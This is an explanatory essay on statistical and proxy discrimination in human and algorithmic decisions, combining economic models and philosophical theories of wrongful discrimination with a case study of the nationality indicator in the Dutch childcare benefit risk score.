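# Proxy and statistical discrimination by algorithms, and when it is wrong

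## What statistical discrimination and proxy discrimination are

Statistical discrimination means treating people differently because of what their group membership seems to predict about them. An employer who passes over women because he expects them to leave sooner is doing it, even if he has nothing against women and would hire one he knew would stay. In proxy discrimination, which is closely related, the decision is based on some other feature, such as a postcode or a first name, that stands in for the group. Economists, lawyers and philosophers developed these ideas for human decisions, but they now come up constantly in arguments about algorithms that predict who will repay a loan, reoffend or fall ill, because such algorithms sort people by whatever correlates with the outcome. The groups usually share a protected trait, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or ethnic origin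 that law or morality restricts as a ground for treating people differently.

Suppose that Mara, who belongs to a minority in her town, asks three banks for the same loan. At the first, the loan officer turns her down because he dislikes the minority. The officer at the second has nothing against her, but he refuses because he believes that members of the minority default more often than other people, and he knows little else about her. The third bank never asks about group membership, but it refuses everyone from certain postcodes because loans there have gone bad more often. Most of the minority live in those postcodes, including Mara.

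Mara gets the same letter from all three, but the remedies differ. A fuller credit record might persuade the officer who reasons from averages, but it would not sway the hostile one. A ban on asking about group membership would not change the postcode rule.

### Distaste and inference

Economists first modelled discrimination as the result of animus, meaning hostility or distaste towards a group. Gary Becker's 1957 model treats animus as a taste that employers pay to indulge. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes the model. Employers lose some satisfaction with each Black worker they hire, although Black and white workers are equally productive, and some employers mind more than others. The market then settles into almost completely segregated firms, unlike real labour markets. Kenneth Arrow also objected that employers without the taste should be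 more profitable and eventually take over the market. Later models of taste-based discrimination address this objection by assuming that job search is slow. If some firms will not hire Black workers, those workers gain less from searching further, so they accept lower offers, and even firms with no prejudice can pay them less.

*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) tries to explain why employers might discriminate even if they have no distaste for women or Black people. Phelps compares such an employer to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to eat at the hotel. The hotel sometimes has the better dinner, but finding out takes time, so the rule is rational if the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time. An employer reasons in the same way if he believes that women or Black applicants are less qualified on average and finds it expensive to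 learn about each one. He uses sex or skin colour as "a proxy for relevant data not sampled".

The model behind the comparison is short. An applicant has a true ability q, which the employer cannot see. He sees a test score y, which equals q plus a random error u that averages zero. How far should he trust the score? That depends on the reliability of the test, w, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability: var(q) / (var(q) + var(u)). Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, put the employer's best estimate in its handiest form:

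estimate = w·y + (1 − w)·(group mean)

The less reliable the test, the more the estimate depends on the average of the applicant's group. Suppose w = 0.6 and mean ability is 100 in group A and 90 in group B. If one applicant from each group scores 100, the employer rates the applicant from A at 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 100, and the applicant from B at 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96. This four-point gap is the same at every score, and an applicant from B would have to score almost 107 to be rated 100. The gap would shrink to one point with a more reliable test at w = 0.9, and grow to the full ten points with a test that measured nothing.

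Aigner and Cain deny that this is discrimination in the economist's sense of unequal pay for equal productivity. Members of B have a true average of 90 and the employer rates them at 90 on average, so the group as a whole is paid what its work is worth. But among people whose true ability is 100, those from A receive an average rating of 100 and those from B an average rating of 96. Aigner and Cain derive this result themselves and regard it as an ordinary result of imperfect information, which also disadvantages able people within each group. An able member of B may reply that she objects to being rated lower because of the other members of B. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether to compare groups or individuals.

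Aigner and Cain also question the economist Lester Thurow's definition of statistical discrimination as judging a person by the average of her group instead of by her own characteristics. They ask whether a test score is one of her own characteristics or refers to the average of everyone with that score. Any prediction about a person rests on what happened with other people who resembled her in some respect, so the objection to statistical discrimination has to be about which generalisations people use, and on whom, not just that they generalise.

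Statistical discrimination does not require unequal averages. Suppose both groups have a mean of 100, but the test is noisier for B, with a reliability of 0.3 against 0.6 for A. Two applicants who score 120 get ratings of 112 (A) and 106 (B), while two who score 80 get 88 and 94. The extra noise hurts strong members of B and helps weak ones, and if pay equals the rating, the two groups earn the same on average. But a loan decision is yes or no. If a lender accepts only people rated 110 or higher, an applicant from A needs a score of about 117 and one from B needs about 133, so fewer members of B qualify even though the groups are equally able. If the cutoff were well below the average, more members of B than of A would qualify. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American university entrance exam, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than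 for white ones.

### Beliefs that come true and beliefs that are false

Phelps takes the difference between the groups as given. Arrow argued that the employer's own belief could produce it. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed this idea in a 1993 model, which Onuchic sets out step by step. All workers start unskilled. Each has a private cost of acquiring a skill, and the costs follow the same distribution in both groups. Firms want skilled workers in the better-paid jobs, but they cannot see who has trained. They see only a noisy signal and the worker's group. Suppose firms expect few members of group B to have trained. They will think a good signal from a B worker is probably luck. Training therefore leads to a better-paid job less often for B workers, fewer of them train, and the firms' expectation turns out to be correct. With a different starting belief, the same workers and firms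 could have settled at a higher level of training, where both would be better off.

An employer in that bad equilibrium holds a true belief, and checking his predictions against results would reveal no error. Accuracy is a weak defence on its own because it doesn't show whether the pattern would exist if nobody acted on it. In Coate and Loury's model, nobody gains from the pattern, and white workers would lose nothing if Black workers moved to the better equilibrium. In a later model by Andrea Moro and Peter Norman, where the two groups' wages depend on each other, the favoured group can profit from it.

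Beliefs about groups may also be wrong. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) distinguish accurate statistical discrimination, where the decision-maker's beliefs about the groups are right, from the inaccurate kind, where those beliefs are wrong. They ran a hiring experiment in which some participants answered a series of questions as "workers". Others, as "employers", saw profiles of 20 workers, which listed country, sex and age among details such as favourite drinks, and named the highest wage they would pay each one. Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done, if anything, slightly better on the task. A researcher who assumed that employers knew the facts would have to conclude that they disliked Americans. But the employers told Bohren and colleagues that they expected Americans to do much worse, and this mistake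 explained most of the gap in offers. Employers who then saw the true averages changed their offers in the right direction.

The task was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how common such mistakes are in real hiring. It does show that inaccurate beliefs can easily be mistaken for animus, a possibility economists have rarely checked. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018, and found seven that tested for inaccurate beliefs. Aigner and Cain had given a reason not to test for them, arguing that firms that misjudge workers lose money and competition drives them out. But that holds only where firms find out that they were wrong, and a lender that never lends to a group can't observe whether its members would repay.

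Phelps did not think his theory excused discrimination, whatever belief lay behind it. "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical," he wrote at the end of the article.

### When the rule comes from data

A learned model does roughly what Phelps's employer does, but by curve-fitting instead of reasoning. Developers collect records of past cases, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid. They pick a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. A learning procedure then adjusts the weights on the available features until the predictions match the records as closely as it can manage, and somebody sets a cutoff above which the bank lends. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook on machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that complaints of discrimination can sound odd here, because many such systems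 are meant to work out how to treat different people differently. They object to treatment that systematically puts one social group at a disadvantage.

A learned model still differs from Phelps's employer, who holds a belief about women that one could ask him to defend. The model's generalisation results from fitting it to data. Nobody chose that generalisation, quite possibly nobody knows of it, and it doesn't come from any attitude towards the group.

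The generalisation may also rest on many features at once. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats this as a separate problem, because learned models pick up traits that correlate with protected ones even when the protected ones are missing from the data. In the example of the groups with means of 100 and 90, suppose the developers build a blind model, one trained and used without the protected trait as an input. It uses the test score and a postcode, and postcode is related to ability only because of who lives there. B makes up four-fifths of the residents in one district and one-fifth in another, so the district averages are 92 and 98. With a weight on the test still close to 0.6, a person who scores 100 is rated about 97 in the mostly-B district and about 99 in the other. Members of A who live in the mostly-B district get the 97 as well. If the developers add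 a first name, a school and a favourite shop, the features together identify the group more accurately, and the ratings move back towards the 96 and 100 that an employer who could see the group would give.

For Phelps, race is a proxy for missing information about ability, but in the later debate about algorithms, the proxy is a feature such as postcode, which stands in for race. People disagree about how closely a feature must be tied to a protected trait to count as a proxy, and about whether that tie must explain why the feature is useful.

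Algorithms can also affect more people than a single loan officer can. If one officer dislikes Mara's group, she can try another, but when a bank runs one model, any pattern in it affects every applicant in every branch. This uniformity also makes a model easier to examine than a group of officers, since an auditor can change one entry in an application and run it again. A rule that doesn't refer to groups can still perpetuate a difference between them. Onuchic describes a model by Yeon-Koo Che, Kyungmin Kim and Weijie Zhong in which a platform rates sellers without regard to their identity and gets information about a seller only when someone buys from them. If buyers avoid sellers from one group, good ratings in that group end up based on less evidence, which gives buyers a reason to keep avoiding those sellers.

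Human implicit bias lies somewhere between Phelps's calculating employer and the learned model. A manager with an implicit bias reacts to a name or a face without awareness or control, and may sincerely reject the stereotype. As with the model, the decision doesn't rest on a belief he endorses. The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) lists subtle discrimination separately from both intentional discrimination and statistical profiling, and this manager roughly fits that category. But at some level he still represents the applicant as a woman, or as Black, whereas a regression on postcodes need not represent sex or race at all. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also reports a warning from cognitive psychologists that tests designed for human implicit bias can mislead when researchers apply them to algorithms.

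### Disadvantage because of a trait

Whether the postcode model discriminates, or only produces results that look like discrimination, depends on what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from a generic definition: to discriminate against someone is to disadvantage her because of a trait she has. This definition is deliberately neutral, so an act can satisfy it and still be permissible. What makes discrimination wrong, when it is wrong, is a separate question with several competing answers.

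Requiring disadvantage excludes some cases from the definition. Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, imagines a diagnostic model that uses sex and ethnicity because disease risk varies with both. Doctors treat whoever tests positive, and the extra accuracy leaves everyone better off. The model distinguishes between groups without disadvantaging any of them. If the same model were used in a country that murders women who test positive, the disadvantage would be enormous, but Thomsen would attribute it to what the authorities do with the diagnosis. In credit and hiring, the prediction is harder to separate from its use, because the purpose of the score is to decide whom to refuse.

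The word "because" is harder to interpret. On one reading, it refers to the agent's motivating reasons. I disadvantage you because you are a woman if your being a woman is one of my reasons for acting. It need not be my only reason, and I need not dislike women. A boss who fires a woman because he expects women of her age to take leave after a pregnancy, and wants a full staff, still disadvantages her because she is a woman. So Phelps's employer discriminates on this reading, just as the hostile one does. Implicit bias is harder to fit to this reading, because the biased person may not notice what is influencing him. Some philosophers reply that an association can motivate a person without his noticing. Implicit bias then still counts as discrimination, but conscious and unconscious discrimination become the same kind of act, and many people feel that they are not.

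On the other reading, "because" is causal. The trait has to explain the disadvantage, whatever anyone was thinking. The usual test is counterfactual, such as whether a woman who lost her job would have kept it if she had not been a woman. This reading easily covers implicit bias, but it is too broad. If a landlord turns away a tenant for her religion, and she has that religion because her grandparents taught it to her parents, then their teaching is also a cause of the refusal, but nobody would say that he refused her because of it.

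The philosopher Lily Hu has found a deeper difficulty with the test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on discrimination illustrates with a woman whose boss fires her for rejecting his advances. If she were a man and the boss were still attracted to her, he would still fire her, so her sex made no difference. But if the boss were attracted only to women, he would make no advances and fire nobody, so her sex did make a difference. To choose between these scenarios, we must already have decided whether suffering for someone's attraction to you counts as suffering for your sex, which is the question the test was meant to settle.

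This choice matters a great deal for algorithms because a model has no motives, so it cannot discriminate on the motivational reading. Only people can, such as the developer who selected the inputs or the manager who kept the system running after the complaints came in. If none of them ever had the group in mind, then on this reading nobody discriminated, however unequal the results. On the causal reading, a model can discriminate if the trait explains the lower score. But Hu's problem then returns. Suppose Mara did not belong to the minority. The postcode rule would still refuse her if she lived at the same address, but she might get the loan if we let her address change along with her group, as it probably would have.

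The causal reading seems better for this subject, because the motivational reading rules out discrimination in most of the disputed cases before anyone has examined them. But the causal reading is usable only with some limit on which causal routes count, and there is no agreed way to set that limit. Thomsen requires that group membership "suitably" cause the treatment and admits that the word is vague.

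### Direct and indirect discrimination

Philosophers and lawyers divide discrimination into two forms. Direct discrimination disadvantages people on the basis of a protected trait, as when an employer refuses to hire women. Indirect discrimination disadvantages people through a rule that does not mention the trait but burdens people who have it more than others. The encyclopedia's example is a firm that dismisses everyone under five foot ten. The corresponding terms in American law, disparate treatment and disparate impact, are close but not exact equivalents.

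Direct and indirect discrimination can each be deliberate or unintentional. The manager with an implicit bias discriminates directly without meaning to, and a misogynist who adopts the height rule to exclude women discriminates indirectly on purpose. Thomsen makes the same point with four hiring models. Two use sex as an input, and the other two use only features, such as height, that predict job performance merely because they correlate with sex. Within each pair, one employer wants to keep women out and the other doesn't know the model will have this effect. Thomsen argues that whether a model discriminates directly or indirectly depends entirely on the features it uses, not on what the employer wants, so the two models that use sex as an input discriminate directly and the other two indirectly.

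The philosopher Andrew Altman distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination differently. Southern states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Although the tests never mentioned race, Altman classes them as direct discrimination because the people who wrote and applied them had a racial aim. Thomsen responds with the example of an inept misogynist who favours applicants from certain schools and with certain hobbies because he believes this will exclude women. His information is out of date, and the policy disadvantages no woman. It would be strange to say either that the policy directly discriminates against women or that no discrimination took place. The sensible description is that he discriminated directly in choosing the policy, but the policy itself did not discriminate, even indirectly. On this view, the literacy tests involved two wrongs, a directly discriminatory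 decision and an indirectly discriminatory test, and the people responsible are no less to blame.

Some cases are hard to classify as direct or indirect discrimination. Suppose that every woman were under five foot ten and every man over it. The height rule would then pick out exactly the women without mentioning them. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen put this in a separate category, neither direct nor indirect. Ordinary proxies are imperfect, so they also affect people outside the group. The postcode rule, for example, also excludes Mara's neighbours from the majority, and philosophers have not settled whether those neighbours are victims of indirect discrimination against a group they don't belong to.

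Many people, and much of the law, consider direct discrimination worse than indirect discrimination. One argument for this is that direct discrimination has a stronger effect, because a rule about women affects every woman, while a rule about height affects only some. Thomsen tests the argument on two toy models. The first gives sex a weight of 2 and another feature a weight of 100, so sex hardly ever changes the result. The second leaves sex out and gives a weight of 5,000 to a feature on which women tend to score high, so that feature almost entirely determines the outcome. These models are contrived, and Thomsen grants that if two models predict the same outcome as accurately as possible, the one that includes sex will not give it less weight than the other gives to a mere correlate of sex. Still, one has to look at the weights to see how much a protected trait disadvantages the people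 who have it, since its presence or absence among the inputs is little guide.

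## Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefit risk score

From 2013 to 2018 the Dutch tax administration scored applications for childcare benefit with a model that took account of whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials had included citizenship as an input, so it did not have to be inferred from postcodes or first names. This makes the model an unusually clear case of an algorithm treating people differently on the basis of a trait, but the main theories of wrongful discrimination give different answers about what was wrong with doing so.

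The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the state's share at up to 96 per cent for the poorest families and a third for the richest. The tax administration pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a parent whose advance was too high has to pay some of it back.

### How the score worked

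The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry to parliament, describes how staff built the model. They started with old applications that colleagues had checked by hand and judged correct or incorrect. They tested a list of indicators against these examples and kept the several dozen that helped to predict errors, including income, benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. Parents who paid only a small contribution of their own, for instance, made more mistakes in these examples. The model gave more weight to indicators that better separated correct applications from incorrect ones.

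Once a month, before the payments went out, the model gave every draft decision a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than nine in ten applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, as many as they had staff for. Case handlers saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. They compared each application with the legal requirements and, if something looked wrong, asked the parent for documents. The results of these checks, and of checks on some applications that staff had picked at random, became new training examples. Without the random checks, officials could have learned little about how often low-scoring applications contained errors.

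The indicator for nationality was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as a yes, while a Swede and a Ghanaian both counted as a no. A no raised the score by an amount that depended on the other indicators, but it could never get an application selected on its own. Over the years the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch citizenship, and the effect shrank. Staff removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors. It remained in a related model for rent benefit until April 2019.

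In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, it accepted that officials may look at nationality to decide who is entitled to the benefit, because a foreigner qualifies only if she lives in the country lawfully. But the yes/no indicator did not distinguish foreigners who qualified from those who did not. An indicator that combined nationality with a residence permit, or for EU citizens with registration in a Dutch municipality, would have predicted entitlement better and relied less on nationality alone. Because a less intrusive option existed, the authority concluded that the tax administration had not needed the yes/no indicator. It also found the distinction disproportionate to its aim.

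The government replied to Amnesty International that the model had processed no data on race or ethnicity. Amnesty International answered that nationality is part of ethnicity, and that scoring people by it for fraud control amounts to racial profiling. But the nationality indicator was a rough proxy for ethnic origin, because it missed every member of an ethnic minority who held a Dutch passport and also flagged Swedes. In the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that the model had also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number. According to an internal assessment, this second indicator was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Removing the citizenship question would therefore not have removed all information about foreign origin from the model as long as the second indicator remained.

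### From a score to a debt

A high score first led to a delay. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, new applicants sometimes waited several months for their first payment, while parents who already received the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase. Amnesty International describes the effect more broadly as a suspension of payments. If a parent failed to send the documents, or the tax administration lost them, officials wrongly cut the benefit.

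The ruinous debts came from the recovery rules. If a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or a parent had paid part of her own contribution late, officials could reclaim everything she had received, easily tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, she automatically received a second label of intent or gross negligence, which barred her from paying in instalments. The tax administration also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible. Some families lost their homes, and some parents divorced under the strain.

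These rules applied to Dutch and foreign parents alike, and they affected many parents whom the model had not selected. Anti-fraud teams investigated the customers of whole childcare agencies, and the model played no part in the final settlement after each benefit year. Amnesty International does not attribute all the damage to the algorithm. But parents whom the model selected were more likely to be affected by the rules, and the rules did the most harm to the people it tended to select. The poorest families received the largest benefits, so they had the most to repay. The Ministerie van Financiën later found that between 2014 and 2019 officials had manually reviewed applications for childcare or rent benefit from about 79,000 people selected by the model. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality made up a larger share of this group than of all recipients.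 The ministry also discovered that staff had given the scores to fraud investigators, contrary to what it had told parliament a few months earlier.

The citizenship indicator was probably responsible for less of this than the scandal's reputation suggests. People with the highest scores stood out on many indicators at once, and the ministry concluded that most of them would still have been in the top group if one indicator had been different. A foreign parent who was reviewed would therefore often have been reviewed even if she had been Dutch, so the indicator can't be blamed for everything that happened to these parents. But using it can still be discriminatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boss who fires a woman because she is a woman, and who discriminates even though a senior manager would have fired her anyway for leaking trade secrets. Similarly, the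 citizenship indicator counted against every foreign applicant, even where her income and debts would have been enough to trigger a review.

The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after the government had promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. Compensation has been slow and imprecise. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that a foundation handling claims for extra compensation settles about 300 a month and needs to settle at least 675 to meet the government's deadline at the end of 2027. The newspaper NRC found that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, and the ministry will not ask for that money back, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The courts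 are still extending the state's liability. On 3 December 2026 three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, questioned the government about a judgment that holds the state liable for harm suffered by the children of an affected parent.

### Harm, and whom it falls on

One answer is that using nationality was wrong because it harmed people. On this view, discrimination is pro tanto wrong because of the harm it does. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gives extra weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off and don't deserve to be. Suppose a Swedish engineer and a Ghanaian cleaner both wait two months for their benefit because the score records them as not having Dutch citizenship. The engineer pays the nursery from her savings, while the cleaner falls behind with the rent. For Lippert-Rasmussen, the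 cleaner's delay is worse because it does more damage and because it falls on someone who had less to begin with. If earlier injustice made her poor, she may also complain that the score compounded that injustice.

Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks the harm is cumulative. Many small acts together keep a group at the bottom, although each adds almost nothing. Critics object that this makes it hard to hold any one person responsible, and that reducing inequality may be the job of major institutions rather than individuals. These objections are weaker in the Dutch case, because the tax administration is a major institution and applied the same model to everyone.

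Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* works out what the harm view implies for algorithms. The paper is about indirect discrimination, and the citizenship indicator was a case of direct differential treatment, but most of the argument still applies. Thomsen first asks which classifications are bad for the person classified. In cancer diagnosis, these are the mistaken ones, but a prisoner seeking parole is worse off with a high-risk label even if it is correct. The benefit score resembles the parole case because a parent with a high score had to wait even if her application was flawless.

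On the harm view, the citizenship indicator became wrong only when officials attached it to a punitive check. They had included citizenship partly because foreigners sometimes struggled with the application. If a high score had led to a phone call offering help, the same prediction might have benefited these parents.

Thomsen discusses a difficulty he calls musical chairs. Sometimes the number of bad outcomes is fixed and the algorithm only affects who gets them, so changing the algorithm moves the harm around without reducing it. The Dutch checks came close to this, because their number depended on the available staff. If the model had not used citizenship, some foreign parents would have escaped review, and staff would have checked the next people on the list instead. It is therefore unclear whether the indicator added any harm overall.

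Thomsen replies that the same outcome hurts some people more than others. Suppose the indicator puts ten foreign families on the list in place of ten Dutch ones, and a delay reduces welfare by 1 unit for a family with savings and by 5 units for a family without. If eight of the foreign families and four of the Dutch families have no savings, the total harm is 42 units with the indicator and 26 without it, although officials review the same number of families.

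The numbers are invented, and the real difference may have been much smaller. The next people on the list also had high scores, and high scorers tended to be poor and single whatever their nationality. Removing the indicator might have moved the delay from one struggling family to another. If so, the case against using nationality depends more on another of Thomsen's points, that unequal treatment can hurt a whole group once people learn about it. Members of the group may feel humiliated and stop trusting the authorities, and others may think the treatment confirms their prejudices. These harms affect even foreigners who never applied for childcare benefit, and they don't arise when officials select someone for living far from the nursery.

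Discrimination that harms nobody is the hardest case for the harm view. Philosophers usually imagine an employer who fires a woman because of her sex, but she never learns the reason and soon finds a better job. The Dutch model must have produced thousands of similar cases. About 583,000 households receive the benefit, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, and most applications scored far too low for anyone to review them. For example, a foreign mother's nationality might have raised her score from 0.03 to 0.05, but her money still arrived on time and she never heard of the model. If officials wronged her, they did so without harming her.

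The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Lippert-Rasmussen is willing to say that a harmless act of this kind isn't wrong, and that we are bothered by the discriminator's bad character. Ishida finds a hidden harm: the woman reasonably prefers not to suffer discrimination, and the employer frustrates that preference. But this argument is circular if her preference is reasonable because discrimination harms her. Richard Arneson argues that a strict rule against discrimination prevents more harm than letting people decide case by case, so breaking it is wrong even when nobody suffers.

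Arneson's reply suits the Dutch case best, because a scoring model is a rule, and its designers could not know whose application it would put over the threshold. The drawback is that the mother with the score of 0.05 has no complaint of her own and can only point to how the same indicator affected other parents.

### Looking for disrespect among the officials

She might say instead that the officials failed to respect her. Larry Alexander originally argued that discrimination is wrong when someone acts on a false belief that the victim, or her group, has less moral worth than others. Lippert-Rasmussen tests this with two scientists who perform painful experiments on animals. His example assumes that animals have the same moral status as people. One scientist wrongly believes they count for less, while the other knows they are our equals and experiments on them anyway. The first doesn't seem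 more disrespectful than the second, so disrespect can't consist in a false belief.

Benjamin Eidelson argues that the disrespect lies in how people deliberate. To respect someone as an equal is to find out what her interests are, treat them as reasons, and give them the same weight as anyone else's unless a difference is justified. Both scientists fail to do this. The one who knows better also shows contempt, which explains why his conduct may seem worse. On Eidelson's account, a boss who dismisses a woman because of her sex disrespects her by treating her sex as a reason to discount her interests, whatever he believes about the worth of women.

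Thomsen remarks that accounts which depend on the discriminator's mental state are likely to fit automated systems poorly, because a scoring model has no beliefs and doesn't deliberate. A defender of the disrespect view can reply that one should look at the attitudes of the people behind the model. In many systems this would reveal little, because the model learned the pattern without anyone specifying it. In the Dutch case, officials proposed the nationality indicator, kept it for five years and answered questions about it, and much of this is on record.

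The Ministerie van Financiën gives two reasons for the original choice. While staff were building the model, there was a public outcry over a criminal gang that had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Staff had also noticed more mistakes in applications from foreigners. Neither reason implies that foreigners matter less. Both are generalisations of the kind Phelps's employer makes, and the first is a poor one, because an indicator meant to catch a Bulgarian fraud scheme also counted against Swedes. Amnesty International infers from the choice that officials thought foreigners more prone to fraud. They may have, but a belief about how people behave is not a belief about their worth, so Alexander's version hardly applies here.

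Eidelson's version fits the case better, especially what happened next. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013. After hearing the tax administration's explanation, he said that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effects. The indicator stayed in the model, which staff evaluated from time to time for its technical performance, the handling of cases and the returns. The ministry has since admitted that nobody reflected enough on the model's purpose or its output as a whole until late 2019. Staff eventually removed citizenship because it had stopped predicting errors. Nothing in the ministry's account suggests that anyone considered the burden on foreign parents with correct applications when deciding whether to keep the indicator.

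In a 2017 letter, the tax administration told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Two years later the head of the benefits division conceded that the administration's statements had been wrong or incomplete. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax administration had misled his staff several times. It may have done so because somebody knew the practice was hard to defend, or because whoever wrote the letter didn't know how the model worked.

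The worst evidence against the officials concerns what they did without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they pulled the records of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Their own quick scan found no link between nationality and benefit abuse, and suggested that a shared location was the likelier connection. Some officials also called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". That phrase shows contempt, but people from the Dutch Caribbean generally hold Dutch passports, so the citizenship indicator would not have counted against them. The phrase is therefore evidence of attitudes in the office, but only indirect evidence of why the model included the indicator.

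The officials may have neglected all parents equally, which would be a terrible way to run a benefit system but not discrimination. They refused payment plans to anyone owing more than €3,000, so they showed little concern for Dutch parents either. On Eidelson's account, they discriminated only if they discounted the interests of foreigners in particular. The indicator is some evidence that they did, because it imposed an extra risk on foreigners only, and nobody seems to have asked whether foreigners should have to bear it. If this was disrespect, the responsibility lies with a series of people who each failed to ask that question.

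Some philosophers would say that this inquiry is misdirected. T. M. Scanlon argues that a person's reasons usually bear on how much we should blame her, not on whether her act was permissible. It is permissible to rescue a drowning man even if you do it only for the reward. Alexander came to think that this argument defeats the disrespect view altogether. Scanlon himself makes an exception for discrimination, since an employer who is free to dismiss someone for many reasons may not dismiss her for being a woman.

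### The social meaning of a citizenship question

Deborah Hellman's account can be applied without knowing what the officials were thinking. She holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans, which depends on what the act expresses given the group's history and the surrounding conventions. Firing a woman because of her sex demeans her, since employers have long treated women as inferior, whereas firing her because her surname has three syllables is arbitrary but expresses nothing about her standing. Hellman adds that only someone with power over another person can demean them in this way. Sophia Moreau doubts this condition, because a male student can demean a female classmate by keeping her out of a study group. Her doubt doesn't affect this case, because a tax authority has so much power over a parent who depends on its payments.

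Hellman's view makes sense of a distinction that the other accounts can struggle with. Officials used a parent's nationality for two purposes. They checked it to see whether she was entitled to the benefit, which the regulator approved and hardly anyone objected to. They also used it to estimate the risk that her application was wrong, which made her nationality a reason to suspect her. Treating foreigners as likely cheats expresses a view of them that asking for a residence permit does not.

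For years, though, parents did not know that the model used their nationality, and it is odd to speak of a message that no one could receive. Hellman can answer that the meaning of an act depends on its best interpretation, so a demeaning act can go unnoticed, as an insult in a foreign language can.

Eidelson raises a more basic doubt about why convention should matter morally at all. A tourist might use a local slur without knowing what it means. If nobody is hurt and he wasn't careless, it is hard to see what he did wrong, although by local convention he insulted someone. If somebody is hurt, the harm explains the wrong, and if he knew or should have known what the word meant, his attitude explains it. Either way the convention seems to add nothing, and Hellman's view reduces to one of the other two.

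According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her defenders can reply in two ways. First, they can say that social meaning is more than convention, because interpreting an act means asking what attitude one can reasonably attribute to the person who performed it. This differs from both reporting local usage and discovering what that person actually felt. Second, they can argue, as Andrea Sangiovanni does, that a demeaning act can do a distinct kind of harm by denying a person the recognition she needs to value who she is.

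Reasonable attribution is an attractive standard for algorithms because it lets us assess what an institution did even when no single official had a clear motive. A parent can ask what treating citizenship as a risk implies about people like her, and the answer doesn't depend on what the data specialist was thinking in 2013. Sangiovanni's argument fits this case less well, because the indicator can hardly make it more difficult for a woman to value herself until she learns about it, for example from the newspapers.

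### Moreau's three ways of failing to treat people as equals

Moreau thinks each of these theories offers a single explanation where there are several. In her view, discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as the equals of others, and it can do this in three ways, each of which is enough to make it wrong.

Discrimination can subordinate a group, which means keeping its social standing below that of others. Members of a subordinated group have less power, other people take their complaints less seriously, and they are stereotyped. Moreau stresses that ordinary arrangements help to sustain this, because they suit the dominant group so well that everyone else looks deviant. The benefit application, for example, was easiest for people who knew Dutch and Dutch bureaucracy, and when others made mistakes, the model treated their foreign nationality as a risk factor.

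Discrimination can also take away what Moreau calls deliberative freedom. People should be able to decide where to work or how to live without always having to treat a trait such as their ethnic origin as a disadvantage. This right is limited when exercising it would burden others too much. The parents didn't know about the indicator, so they could not have taken it into account in their choices at the time. After the scandal broke, they could. For instance, a foreign mother might not claim a benefit she was entitled to because she was afraid of an investigation.

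Finally, discrimination can deny people a basic good, something they need to be, and be seen as, full and equal participants in society. Childcare is plausibly such a good, because a single parent who can't pay for it may have to give up her job. This part of the theory explains why using the same indicator would seem much less serious in a less important system, such as one that picks library accounts to audit.

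Critics reply that these are one wrong described in three ways. A basic good is by definition one that people need for equal standing, so denying it to them looks like a form of subordination. The people who have to treat a trait as a constant burden also seem to be mainly those whose group is disadvantaged everywhere. If all three are forms of subordination, the theory isn't pluralist, and we still have to explain why subordination is bad. The obvious answers are that it harms people or disrespects them.

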